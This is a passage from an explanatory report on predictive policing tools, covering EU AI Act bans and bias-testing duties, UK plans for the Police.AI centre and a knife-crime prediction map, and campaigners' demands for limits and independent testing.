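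The argument for a ban is strongest where a high score can put someone in jail and no independent measure of the offence exists, as with a bail tool that predicts drug arrests. It is much weaker for a tool that directs burglary patrols in a city that surveys victims in every district, because officials there can check the tool against the surveys and withdraw it if it is inaccurate.

### Rules in the European Union

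The European Union has banned some of these tools and supervises others. Its AI Act prohibits systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. A developer can argue that the ban doesn't cover a tool because it also uses other evidence. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover place-based tools like PredPol.

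Other tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending count as high-risk, which brings duties instead of a ban. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties for several kinds of high-risk system, including those for law enforcement. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

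| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Applies now |
| Duties to examine the data behind high-risk systems for bias | Will apply from 2 December 2027 |

The duties fit the problem of crime records fairly well. *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Until December 2027, an official who wants this work done will have to write it into the contract.

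Developers also need to know people's race or ethnicity to check how a tool treats different groups, but European data protection law restricts the use of this information. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows developers of high-risk systems to process it when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also limit access, document their reasons, keep the information from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. The law gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as police forces, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

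Two of these safeguards could interfere with the tests an official needs. An outside auditor may not be able to see the racial data, because the developer can't share it. And a developer who deletes the data after correcting the model will need to collect it again to check whether a feedback loop has brought the bias back.

### Plans and demands in England and Wales

The UK government is expanding police use of AI through Police.AI, a £115 million national centre that it announced in January 2026 and that was due to open that April. According to Science and Technology in Policing, the centre will develop and test tools, then offer those that meet its standards to all 43 forces in England and Wales. A public registry will tell people how their local force uses AI, and a separate office is looking for gaps and potential bias in police data. This fits the view of Alex Murray, the police lead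 for AI, that dealing with bias is a job for data scientists.

The government also wants a national place-based tool. In August 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where knife crime and other offences are likely. It is meant to be working by 2030. The choice of label will matter a great deal because police discover many knife-possession offences by searching people, so a map trained on those records would partly predict where officers search. Hospital admissions for stab wounds could provide an independent check.

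Campaigners want firmer limits. The Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* advertised a public meeting in September 2026 about the Metropolitan Police's use of "crime-predicting" technologies, where a coalition of campaigners would discuss how councils could invest in community safety instead. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the human rights organisation Liberty, calls for binding rules on what data police can feed into AI systems, a traceable record of how each decision was made, and a right for the people affected to challenge it. Liberty also wants compulsory independent testing before and during use, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and a regulator to enforce the rules.

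Police.AI's design meets the demand for independent testing less well than it meets the other demands. The centre is responsible for developing, evaluating and rolling out the same tools, so it will be judging products it helped to create and is funded to spread. Outsiders could check its judgement if it published its test results, including those for tools it rejects, but the announcement promises only a register of how forces use AI.
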